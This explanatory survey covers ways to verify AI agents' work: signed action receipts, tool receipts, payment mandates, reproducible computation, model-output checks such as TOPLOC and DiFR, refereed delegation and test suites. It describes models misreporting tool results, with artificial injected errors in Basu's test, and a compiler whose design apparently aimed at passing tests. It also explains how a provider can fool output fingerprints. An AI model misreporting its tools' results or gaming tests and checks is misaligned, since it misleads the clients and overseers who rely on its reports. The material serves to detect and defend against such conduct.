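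The receipts do not show that anything happened after the decision. In Farley's words, an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance". The tool might have failed, or the agent might never have used the permission. To show what happened, the operator has to issue a second receipt after the call. Both kinds of receipt have an optional field for a digest of a tool's output.

Each receipt can also contain a digest of the whole receipt before it, which links them into a chain. If someone changes a receipt or removes one from the middle, the digest in the next receipt no longer matches. But if someone removes receipts from the end, the remaining digests still match. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, since the receipt an operator wants to hide is usually the latest. An operator could also keep two different chains and show each to a different auditor.

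Sirkkavaara's format, which also lets an outsider re-derive its verdicts, uses counters to reduce the problem of withheld receipts. Suppose a checkpoint issues five receipts, numbered 0 to 4, each with a running count of the receipts so far. If the operator withholds number 2, the gap is obvious. If it withholds numbers 3 and 4, the last remaining receipt has a count of 3, so the set looks complete. A final seal that gives the total as 5 would expose this, unless the operator withholds the seal too. Then only outside evidence helps, such as a third party's timestamp showing that five receipts existed at noon.

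A decision receipt may also include the evidence behind the decision, such as an administrator's statement that the agent had the right to use some data. But the checkpoint writes the whole receipt, so it could insert the administrator's name without asking, or sign the statement with its own key. Farley therefore tells verifiers to count a statement as independent only if another party signed it and the verifier obtained that party's key separately. Even then, the signed statement doesn't refer to the particular decision, so the same statement can appear in many receipts.

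### Receipts from the agent's runtime

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses receipts for a different purpose, to catch a model misreporting what its tools returned. Suppose a user asks an agent to look for emails from Alice. The model requests a search, and the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, runs it and stores a receipt. The receipt contains a number, the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the count of results, some extracted facts such as senders, and the time. The model receives the output and the receipt's number.

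The model labels each claim in its answer by source, for instance as a direct tool result, an inference or a statement that the tool found nothing, and cites the receipt that supports it. A checking program then looks up the receipts. If a search found three emails and the model reports five, the program flags the claim. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so the program checks only that there were emails from Alice to infer it from.

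To test the system, Basu built 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He inserted errors into 1,200 of them and left 600 clean. The receipts caught the following shares of each kind of error:

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A claim that the tool found nothing, when it had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
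| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and about 12 milliseconds of extra time per response. The best alternative he tried, a trained classifier, caught 68% and raised false alarms on 10%. But the six kinds of error were equally common, and their detection rates average about 87%, not 91%. The errors were also artificial, and a real model may mislead in subtler ways. For example, it may paraphrase an email so that its tone changes, which a receipt with counts and senders would not reveal.

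The runtime protects each receipt with an HMAC, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't invent a valid receipt. Basu calls these receipts signed, but unlike a public-key signature, an HMAC can only be checked with the secret key used to create it, and anyone who has that key can also create valid codes. The client therefore can't check the receipts unless the provider shares the key, and once it does, either of them could have made any given receipt and an outsider can't tell which. An HMAC is fast and is sufficient for a runtime to check its own model. To convince an outsider, the runtime would need to sign receipts with a private key and make the matching public key available.

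Basu says that changing the count of results would invalidate a receipt, but his printed formula also leaves out both the count and the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5, and the receipt would still pass verification. The formula does cover the digest of the tool's raw output, so anyone who still had that output could recount the results.

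### Receipts from the service that received the action

A runtime's receipts can be trusted only as far as its operator can. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the services called by the agent write the receipts, because they hold keys that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

The agent's owner has a public encryption key. The organization that issues the agent's access token puts this key in the token and signs the token, so the agent can't substitute another key. When the agent calls a service, the service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request. The service then writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the input and output, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted receipt and publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Later, the owner computes the token's digest, searches the log for matching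 entries, and checks and decrypts them.

The log also prevents someone with a stolen key from getting around its revocation by backdating receipts. The log adds its own time to each entry, and verifiers reject every entry logged after the service revoked the key, whatever time the receipt itself contains.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28 milliseconds. These times exclude network delays because the test used a local imitation of the log. The larger problem is getting a complete record. An agent that acts without calling any participating service produces no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish it from an idle agent. A service can withhold a receipt or cooperate with the agent's operator to write a false one. The log's operator could return only ten of twenty matching entries, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests submitting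 each receipt to several independent logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it locally.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that only Sello has all four properties he considers necessary. He chose the properties himself, and at least one score looks harsh. He gives Signet, a project for MCP tools, a "no" on signing by the receiver, even though the tool's server signs its responses with its own key.

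### Signed mandates in payments

In payments, the client signs as well. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shopping agent show a merchant that a person authorized a purchase. The person signs a mandate, which corresponds to the signed specification in the ticket exchange.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. Older descriptions, such as one by PayPal, use the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate. If the user is present, the agent obtains a finished checkout that the merchant has signed. The user reviews it on a trusted screen, which must not depend on a language model, and signs mandates that include the checkout's digest. If the user will be absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance that limit the purchase. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular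 purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the limits, then return signed receipts.

Similarly, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, introduced with Google, describes a chain of signed credentials as evidence that an agent stayed within the scope a person delegated to it. The credentials use SD-JWT, a format that lets the holder reveal some signed fields and withhold others, so a merchant does not have to learn everything the user authorized.

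Despite the name, the credentials record only the part of the user's intent that was written down and authorized. In AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and then drafts the mandate. The specification leaves open how the agent does the first step. Suppose the ticket client asks an agent to buy a scanner for the door for under €100. The agent drafts a mandate for "one ticket scanner, at most €100", and the client signs it. The agent then buys a scanner that reads only printed tickets, though most guests have theirs on their phones. The purchase is within the limits and every signature is valid, so in a dispute the documents would support the merchant.

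### Do receipts make the work trustworthy?

Some proposals treat receipts as evidence that an agent deserves trust. Farley defines a trust tier called "evidenced" for agents whose receipts demonstrate "a track record of trustworthy behavior". These receipts can record, for example, that an agent won contests against other agents or obeyed restrictions. Operators can use the tier to decide which tools an agent may use. But an agent can build such a record on easy tasks, and an operator who can hide the latest receipts can make the record look better. A client also can't learn much about the quality of a report from the fact that the agent obeyed restrictions.

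A signature can be valid even when the answer it covers is wrong. Chueayen states that a verified receipt doesn't show that a decision was correct or that the policy behind it was appropriate. Basu warns that an agent can faithfully repeat a tool's wrong data and still get the label "Fully Verified". In his test, 98.7% of the claims with this label were correct, and most of the errors came from the tool.

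Receipts are meant to make denial, substitution and later editing detectable, not to show that the work is correct. A provider who signed the digest of [1,2,3,4] can't claim to have delivered [1,3,4] unless it argues that someone stole its key. If a report turns out to be wrong, receipts for the tool calls can show whether a tool returned bad data or the model misreported good data. Receipts don't always help the client, though. The ticket client signed the wrong criteria, so the signed record mainly helps the provider, who can prove that the client agreed to them.

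Receipts can also support checks of the work itself. In Basu's system, the checking program compared the model's claims with the receipts, and AP2 mandates give the merchant limits to check. In both cases a separate comparison finds the error, and the signature or code only protects the data from tampering. This comparison is most useful when the deliverable should report what a tool returned. For a design or a legal opinion, the receipts may hold nothing to compare it with.

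### How established these formats are

None of these receipt formats is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard. Farley, Chueayen and Sirkkavaara published theirs as Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them. The IETF's tracker listed version 02 of Farley's draft as an individual document outside its publication streams. RFC 8785, which several of these formats build on, is an informational document rather than a standard. The tool-receipt and Sello papers each have a single author. Mastercard maintains Verifiable Intent, which is at draft version 0.1.

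Many of the authors also have a commercial interest. Farley works at ScopeBlind, which makes the main software for his receipts, and Chueayen and Sirkkavaara represent companies or projects with their own products. Gomes Marques (2026) writes for Asqav, and *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* matches receipt fields to record-keeping duties under laws such as the EU AI Act. A commercial interest doesn't make a format bad, and several of these authors are unusually frank about their formats' limits, but their statements about adoption need independent confirmation.

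So far, there is little adoption of signed receipts. Farley lists eleven implementations, eight of them from ScopeBlind or its sister project, Veritas Acta. Of the other three, Microsoft's toolkit reads receipts but doesn't issue them, Amazon's evaluates policies, and the entry for Rekor, a public log, describes a proof of concept. Farley also reports more than 10,000 downloads a month, which shows some interest from developers but not that anyone has relied on a receipt in a dispute. Sirkkavaara says his format is in use but names no users. Figuera says that no one has adopted Sello, because services currently have no reason to issue receipts. He thinks this could change if regulators required receipts or if payment depended on them.

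The payment protocols have larger backers. According to Eco, a vendor in this field, sixty organizations endorsed AP2 at its launch. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* lists Google, IBM, Fiserv and Checkout.com among the companies committed to Verifiable Intent, and Mastercard plans to build it into its payment service for agents. These promises of support don't show how many purchases already carry a signed mandate.

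## When can an outsider recompute the result?

A receipt can tie a result to its inputs, but it doesn't show that the result follows from them. An outsider can sometimes check this by recomputing the result and comparing it with the original.

Suppose the ticket agent writes a short program, runs it on the scan log and delivers the cleaned list. A verifier then marks all three criteria as met. An outsider could rerun the program, the model or the verifier's check, and a matching result would support a different claim in each case.

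| What the outsider reruns | What a match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program on the data | The list is the program's real output, which amounts to conformance if the specification fixes the method | Whether the method was the right one |
| The model on the prompt | Provenance: the text came from the model that the provider named | Whether the text is correct |
| The check on the evidence | Conformance: the verdict follows from the stated rules and evidence | Whether the rules and evidence were good enough |

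Comparing digests is enough to establish identity, and no rerun can establish adequacy.

### Getting the same bytes twice

Software developers have long rerun each other's work. A build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program, is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a byte-for-byte identical program. Outsiders can then repeat the build and compare digests to detect a tampered program, even if the build service signed it.

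Few builds are reproducible without deliberate work. Compilers and packaging tools may write the date or the name of the developer's folder into the program. Two computers may list the same files or finish parallel tasks in different orders. Developers have to remove these differences one by one, for instance by sorting the file lists and setting every timestamp to the date of the last change to the source.

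They also have to pin the environment by recording the exact version of everything the build uses, preferably with a digest. An instruction to install "the latest version" of a library can produce different programs in March and October. Data analysis has the same problem. An agent that delivers a forecast should also provide its code, a snapshot of the data, its library versions and the seed, or starting value, of any random-number generator. Otherwise the client may get different numbers and not know why. If small differences don't matter, the two sides should agree on a tolerance before comparing results.

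A match rules out tampering between the source code and the program, but it doesn't rule out a bug in the source code or a back door that its author put there. Every build would contain the same flaw, so the builds would still match.

### When checking costs less than redoing

Rerunning a long computation normally takes as much work as doing it the first time, but some results take much less work to check. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a well-known example in the 1970s. A provider multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and delivers the product C. Recomputing C by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. The verifier instead sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by coin toss and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes only about 3n² multiplications, because the verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors.

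Suppose the provider gets one entry wrong:

```
A = | 1 2 |    B = | 5 6 |    AB = | 19 22 |    C = | 19 22 |
    | 3 4 |        | 7 8 |         | 43 50 |        | 43 51 |
```

There are four possible vectors, and two of them expose the mistake.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | passes |
| (1,0) | (19,43) | (19,43) | passes |
| (0,1) | (22,50) | (22,51) | fails |
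| (1,1) | (41,93) | (41,94) | fails |

A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. The product passes only if every entry of Dr is 0. Changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by d. So for any outcome of the other coin tosses, at most one of the two values of the jth entry of r lets the product pass.

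If each round uses fresh coin tosses, a wrong product passes all 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. A correct product always passes. For n = 10,000, the 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for redoing the work.

The provider must not know the vectors in advance. A provider who knew that the verifier would use only (1,0) could have delivered the wrong matrix above without being caught. The test also needs exact arithmetic, because rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when the product is right.

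### Why a model's output is hard to repeat

Most of a language model's computing time goes to matrix products, where rounding causes problems. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

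Rerunning a prompt on the same model often doesn't reproduce the output, even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on the model Qwen-3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The text one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. These rounding differences slightly change the model's scores for possible next tokens, usually without affecting the text. But if two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one is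 chosen, and the rest of the text continues from a different token.

Thinking Machines showed that chip software can largely avoid rounding differences between runs on fixed hardware by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A verifier with the same setup can then require an exact match. But providers use different chips and software, so an outsider usually needs a way to tell harmless rounding differences from a changed model.

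Providers have an incentive to change the model because they can save money by storing its weights with fewer bits or substituting a smaller model. Changes can also be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Moonshot AI, which makes the model Kimi K2, found that the versions some companies served matched the reference version only 61–72% on rough statistics of tool use.

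### Allowing for rounding

TOPLOC and DiFR are methods for checking a model's output despite rounding. In both, the verifier runs the model over the provider's finished text, which is faster than generating it because the chip can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model on computers that the project didn't have to trust, reports checks that take as little as a hundredth of the generation time.

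*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. Each fingerprint packs the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer into 258 bytes. It uses the largest numbers because rounding mostly affects small ones. The verifier recomputes them and compares each one's exponent, which gives its rough size, and its mantissa, which gives its digits. In the usual 16-bit format, the text fails the check if more than 38 exponents differ or if the digits differ too much on average.

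In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and when they switched to another model, nearly all did. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. But the researchers had set the thresholds using some of the same measurements, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data. Creating the fingerprints added about 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and validation took 81 milliseconds.

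Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic unless the provider and verifier use the same setup. They also describe how a provider can cheat by writing the text with a model that is cheaper to run, then running the promised model over it once to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the text could come from anywhere. A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the promised model over the text, but not that the model wrote it.

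DiFR's main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. At temperatures above zero, common software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier has the provider's seed, it can recreate the random numbers. Suppose the verifier's totals are 8.31 for "door" and 8.30 for "gate", but the provider's text has "gate". Rounding could easily explain the difference of 0.01. If the text instead has "tacos", with a total of 3.10, the difference of 5.21 needs another explanation. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens in honest text matched the verifier's choice.

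Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, where 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered runs and 0.5 means guessing. Token-DiFR reached more than 0.999 within 300 tokens for a model whose weights had been cut from 16 bits to 4. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the simplest version of the method couldn't reliably tell temperature 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mix of chips, but it could when the provider and verifier had matching setups.

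The provider does no extra work, and the verifier runs the model once over each text it checks. Activation-DiFR, a variant that compares compressed internal states as TOPLOC does, detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. It needs 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints, but like TOPLOC it can't show where the text came from.

TOPLOC and both DiFR methods require the model's weights. An outsider can therefore check a company that serves an open model, but only the company can check a closed one. Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the provider's sampling method, except at temperature zero. A dishonest provider could behave well at temperature zero, where it expects checks, and use a cheaper model for everything else.

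A client who buys one short report will also find it harder to check, because a slightly altered model often chooses more than 95% of the same tokens as the original, and evidence of the difference builds up over thousands of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that at the batch sizes they recommend for Token-DiFR, the result applies to the whole batch and not to each text in it. Such a check can show that a provider is generally running the right model, but it leaves uncertain whether that model produced a particular answer.

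An agent's work is harder to recompute because much of the model's input comes from tools, whose outputs can change. A web search, for example, may return different pages next week. To recheck a model's step, an outsider needs the exact tool outputs the model received. Digests of those outputs in a receipt help only if someone has also kept the outputs.

### Finding the step where two providers disagree

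*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. Its software library, RepOps, makes different chips add numbers in the same order, so all honest providers get identical bytes. A client can then give the same job to two providers. If their results differ, at least one is wrong, and a referee with little computing power can find out which. This approach, called refereed delegation, works for both training and running a model.

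Take a training job of 8,000 steps. Each provider saves a checkpoint of the model every 400 steps, 20 in all, and computes its digest. If the final digests differ, the dispute goes as follows:

1. Both providers send the referee their 20 digests. The first pair that differs identifies a stretch of 400 steps.
2. Both rerun that stretch with a checkpoint every 20 steps, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps.
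3. Both rerun those 20 steps with a checkpoint after each one, which identifies the single step where they parted.
4. Both send digests for every operation within that step, such as a matrix product, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
5. The referee carries out that operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

Each provider reruns 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%, before the dispute moves to individual operations. According to Arun and colleagues, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. An honest provider always wins such a dispute, so the client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest.

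This guarantee takes more computation than a spot check because two providers run the whole job. RepOps also slowed a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60% on one type of chip. Arun and colleagues put the total overhead at less than ten times the original computation.

If both providers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. This could happen if they collude or if one company secretly owns both. Arun and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the client can find independent providers. The researchers work for or with Gensyn, which builds systems for this kind of delegated computing.

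### Proofs instead of reruns

An outsider could check a cryptographic proof instead of rerunning the model. The provider would attach a short piece of data showing that it had done the computation correctly, and anyone could check it without trusting the provider. Some of these proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the private data they depend on.

Creating such proofs still takes far too long for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that needs 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving per token for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. A newer system took about 44 minutes per token on a smaller model. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times the computing resources needed to run it.

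Proving that an agent's action satisfies a rule may be much easier than proving how the model arrived at it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes writing the rule in formal logic and translating it into arithmetic, so that the result is 0 if the rule holds and positive if it doesn't. The translation needs only a few conventions:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², which is 0 only if they are equal.
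- "P and Q" becomes the sum of their values, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "P or Q" becomes the product, which is 0 if either is 0.
- "For every item in the list" becomes a sum over the items.

In the ticket case, the numbers scanned exactly once are 1, 3 and 4. The rule that every number x on the output list must be one of these is encoded as the sum of (x − 1)²(x − 3)²(x − 4)² over the list. For [1,3,4] the sum is 0. For [1,2,3,4] it is 4, because 2 contributes 1 × 1 × 4. The empty list also gives 0, so the client would still need the positive requirement.

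An outsider needs the list of numbers to recompute a sum by hand. With a certificate, the agent proves that data satisfying the rule exist, and the receiver checks a short proof without seeing the private data. In Gabbay's scheme, the certificate names the rule, the proposed action, the public data and the approved settings for checking the proof. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails.

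For rules about a longer computation, the data must include the intermediate steps. In Gabbay's example, a table showing that 2² = 4 must also contain rows for 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with pointers from each row to the one it relies on. If the earlier rows are missing, the verifier rejects the certificate for lack of evidence, even though 2² is 4, so a rejection doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

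So far this is a proposal. Gabbay outlines how to connect the logic to existing proof systems but doesn't measure how long the proofs would take. The program that translates the rule could contain bugs. Gabbay also emphasizes that a certificate doesn't show that the chosen rule is the right one.

### Recomputing a verdict

A client may be less interested in how the provider made the deliverable than in why the verifier accepted it. A signed "pass" doesn't answer that. *Recomputable Verification Receipts (RVR)*, a discussion draft for the Ethereum community without an assigned standard number, describes a receipt that lets an outsider derive the verdict again. It has six fields:

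| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| claimDigest | Digest of the claim that the verifier examined |
| evidenceSetDigest | Digest of a list describing all the evidence |
| verificationProfileDigest | Digest of the profile, which fixes the rules of the check |
| outcome | The conclusion |
| reasonCode | A standard code for the reason |
| resultDigest | Digest of the full result |

The outsider also needs the claim, the evidence, the profile and the full result, since digests alone can't be evaluated. The outcome and reason code must agree with the full result, or someone who reads only the summary could get a different verdict from someone who reads the whole file.

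The profile also specifies how a program turns data into bytes. RVR uses its own canonical form instead of JCS and forbids JSON numbers, so ticket numbers would have to be stored as text.

The central rule is that the committed evidence must include every input that could change the outcome, or the profile must identify a fixed version of that input. If a check tests whether a ticket was valid "now", the receipt must specify the time. If the check uses a list of cancelled tickets, the receipt must specify a particular copy of the list. The rule also covers settings on the verifier's computer. It would exclude many AI judges, because a check that calls an online model can give a different answer after the operator updates the model.

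RVR keeps the verifier's conclusion separate from the outsider's attempt to repeat it. The conclusion takes one of three values:

- VERIFIED: the evidence supports the claim under the profile's rules.
- REFUTED: the evidence contradicts the claim.
- UNVERIFIABLE: the evidence justifies neither conclusion.

The attempt to repeat the check has its own three values:

- REPRODUCED: the outsider got exactly the same result.
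- DIVERGED: the outsider completed the check but got something different.
- CANNOT_RECOMPUTE: the outsider couldn't run the check, for example because a required file was missing.

A receipt can be both UNVERIFIABLE and REPRODUCED. Suppose a provider claims that the door's scan log has a certain SHA-256 digest, but the evidence list marks the log as UNAVAILABLE. The verifier can't confirm or refute the claim, so it records UNVERIFIABLE with a reason code for missing evidence. If an outsider runs a separate program on the same claim, evidence list and profile and gets the same result, they have reproduced the verdict but still don't know whether the claim is true.

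If the evidence list instead includes the log, but the outsider can't get a copy, the status is CANNOT_RECOMPUTE, which doesn't count against the claim. In one of the draft's tests, which uses altered evidence, the rerun gives REFUTED but the receipt records a different result, so the status is DIVERGED. A receipt that contradicts itself or leaves out relevant evidence gets none of these values, because the program rejects it before evaluating the claim.

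People often treat a failed rerun as proof that the work was bad, but reproducibility and quality are separate questions. A successful rerun can also mislead, because a provider who dislikes what the scan log would show could mark it as unavailable. The draft acknowledges that reproducing the result confirms only what the evidence list contained, not whether the log was really missing. A client who wants to know that has to require separate evidence that nobody could obtain the log.

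### How many results to check

Checking every result can take too much time or compute even when each check takes little, so verifiers often check a random sample. If a share f of results is false and the verifier checks n results at random, the probability of finding at least one false result is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 5% false results and 60 checks, that is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The total number of results hardly affects this probability, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

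Rarer errors take many more checks to find. If 1% of results are false, 60 checks have about a 45% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance takes 299 checks. If only one result in 1,000 is false, 60 checks have a 6% chance of finding one. Spot checks therefore suit systematic problems, such as a provider using a cheaper model throughout. If one deliverable is crucial, the client should check it directly rather than rely on a random sample.

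These figures assume that the check never misses a false result. If it misses one in five, the 60 checks have about a 91% chance of catching at least one when 5% of results are false.

Spot checks can also discourage cheating. Suppose a cheat gains g from each false result that nobody checks, and loses L if a check exposes it. If the verifier checks each result with probability p, the average gain from cheating is (1 − p)g − pL. Cheating stops being worthwhile when L exceeds g(1 − p)/p.

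| Share of results checked | Loss needed to deter a gain of g |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than g |
| 20% | more than 4g |
| 5% | more than 19g |
| 1% | more than 99g |

If a provider can save $2 by using a cheaper model for a report, and the client checks 5% of reports, the provider must stand to lose more than $38 each time it gets caught for cheating to be unprofitable. If the check misses one false result in five, that figure rises to $48. Refusing to pay for the report may not be a large enough penalty, but the provider could also lose a deposit or future business. An anonymous provider with neither at stake could cheat until someone noticed and then start again under another name.

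The provider also mustn't be able to guess which results the verifier will check. One way to ensure this is to have the provider commit to all its results before the verifier draws the sample. *INTELLECT-2* describes such a scheme, in which computers running a model submit TOPLOC fingerprints and validators may check a random selection, with rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones.

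Large penalties make false alarms more serious. A provider who delivers 1,000 honest results can expect about 50 checks at p = 5%. If each check fails honest work 1% of the time, the provider has about a 40% chance of at least one undeserved penalty. A client should therefore repeat any failed check, preferably with a different method, before imposing a loss of 19 times the gain.

### What agreement can't show

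Several checkers who agree may all be making the same mistake. If they use the same library to read a file and the library drops the last line, they will all miss that line. The RVR draft has programs in Python and TypeScript, but still warns that the number of implementations doesn't measure independence. Checkers should at least disclose which code they share.

Even independent checkers can only reproduce the result of the rule they have. For example, in a thread on *ERC-8274*, a draft Ethereum standard for verifying proofs of AI inference, three participants tested their systems on one deliberately harmless action on a test network. All three computed the action's digest from the published values and got the same 32 bytes, which established that they were talking about the same action. They also found and fixed a bug that appeared only with real, full-length digests.

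Their systems checked different things, though. One proved that the action was on a confidential list of permitted actions. Another only recomputed the digest and confirmed that it matched. The third, a review service, rejected the action with a confidence of 0.84. Its operator attributed this partly to a bug that made the service block every address mentioned in an earlier rejection, including legitimate ones. The AI model behind the service had rated the action as low risk. The rejection still passed all the integrity checks, because its signature was valid and its digests could be recomputed.

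The confidential list also shows that some checks can't be open to everyone. A participant in the thread notes that when a policy stays secret, outsiders can't recompute the result. They can verify a proof that the action satisfied the policy, but they can't judge whether the policy was sensible.

Much paid work can't be recomputed. If an agent hires someone to inspect a roof, an outsider can compare the digests of the photographs and recalculate the repair costs from the inspector's measurements. But the roof may have changed since, and a second inspector might notice other things. An interview, a negotiation or a judgement about whether a report is persuasive could also turn out differently the second time. Such work has no single result for a rerun to match, so the client has to decide whose judgement to accept and on what criteria.

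## How often do tests accept wrong work or reject right work?

A test suite, or collection of tests, acts as a partial specification because it defines the program's required behavior only for the cases it tests.

Suppose the ticket client has worked out the right rule: the list should contain only the numbers scanned exactly once, in their original order. A small suite might look like this:

| Input | Expected output |
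|---|---|
| [] | [] |
| [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | [1,3,4] |

A program that removes only the numbers occurring exactly twice passes all three tests but keeps a ticket that someone scanned three times, so the suite is incomplete in Lahiri's terms. The suite would also be unsound if it rejected correct programs, for instance by calling the function by a name that the client never gave the provider.

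### Large programs built against existing tests

Tests have worked well in some very large projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic (February 2026), describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler suites Carlini used, including the "torture tests" of GCC, a long-established C compiler. It can also build the Linux kernel, several databases and the game Doom.

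Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests for them. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to test because it is one enormous job, and every agent got stuck on the same bug. Carlini therefore used GCC as an oracle, with software that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. Otherwise, the software moved some of those files to GCC and tried again.

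The finished compiler builds many projects but not all, so it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 computers. Even with every optimization turned on, it generates less efficient code than GCC does with every optimization turned off. A test that checks only whether a compiled program gives the right answer won't reveal this inefficiency.

In a code review for Modular, Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, thought that some design choices were aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem. He doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite, and its list of reported bugs seemed to him to confirm this. He was still "generally impressed", according to Simon Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

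The second project had an even better oracle. Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he had agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5 translate it into Rust. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, when the whole suite passed on every platform and he had confirmed that no tests were being skipped.

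By July, about eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and had fixed them all. For example, Bun crashed on certain texts with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte. The limit on the number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. One command added a stray letter to package names.

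According to Sumner, most of these faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The old suite missed them, probably because it was written to catch mistakes in Zig. It had also missed older problems. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes.

Users seem to be running the new version. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found a Bun version number that hadn't been officially released. But Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic and were writing about its models, and failed projects are less likely to get a public write-up. Both also had extensive tests and a trusted older program to compare with, while the ticket client has neither.

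### Tests that reject right work

The best evidence on faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source Python projects. Each task combines a description of a problem with the tests that developers wrote when they fixed it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model's change has to pass two sets of tests, which the model doesn't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change if nothing else has broken.

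Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, so a different correct fix may fail them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed fair. These 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

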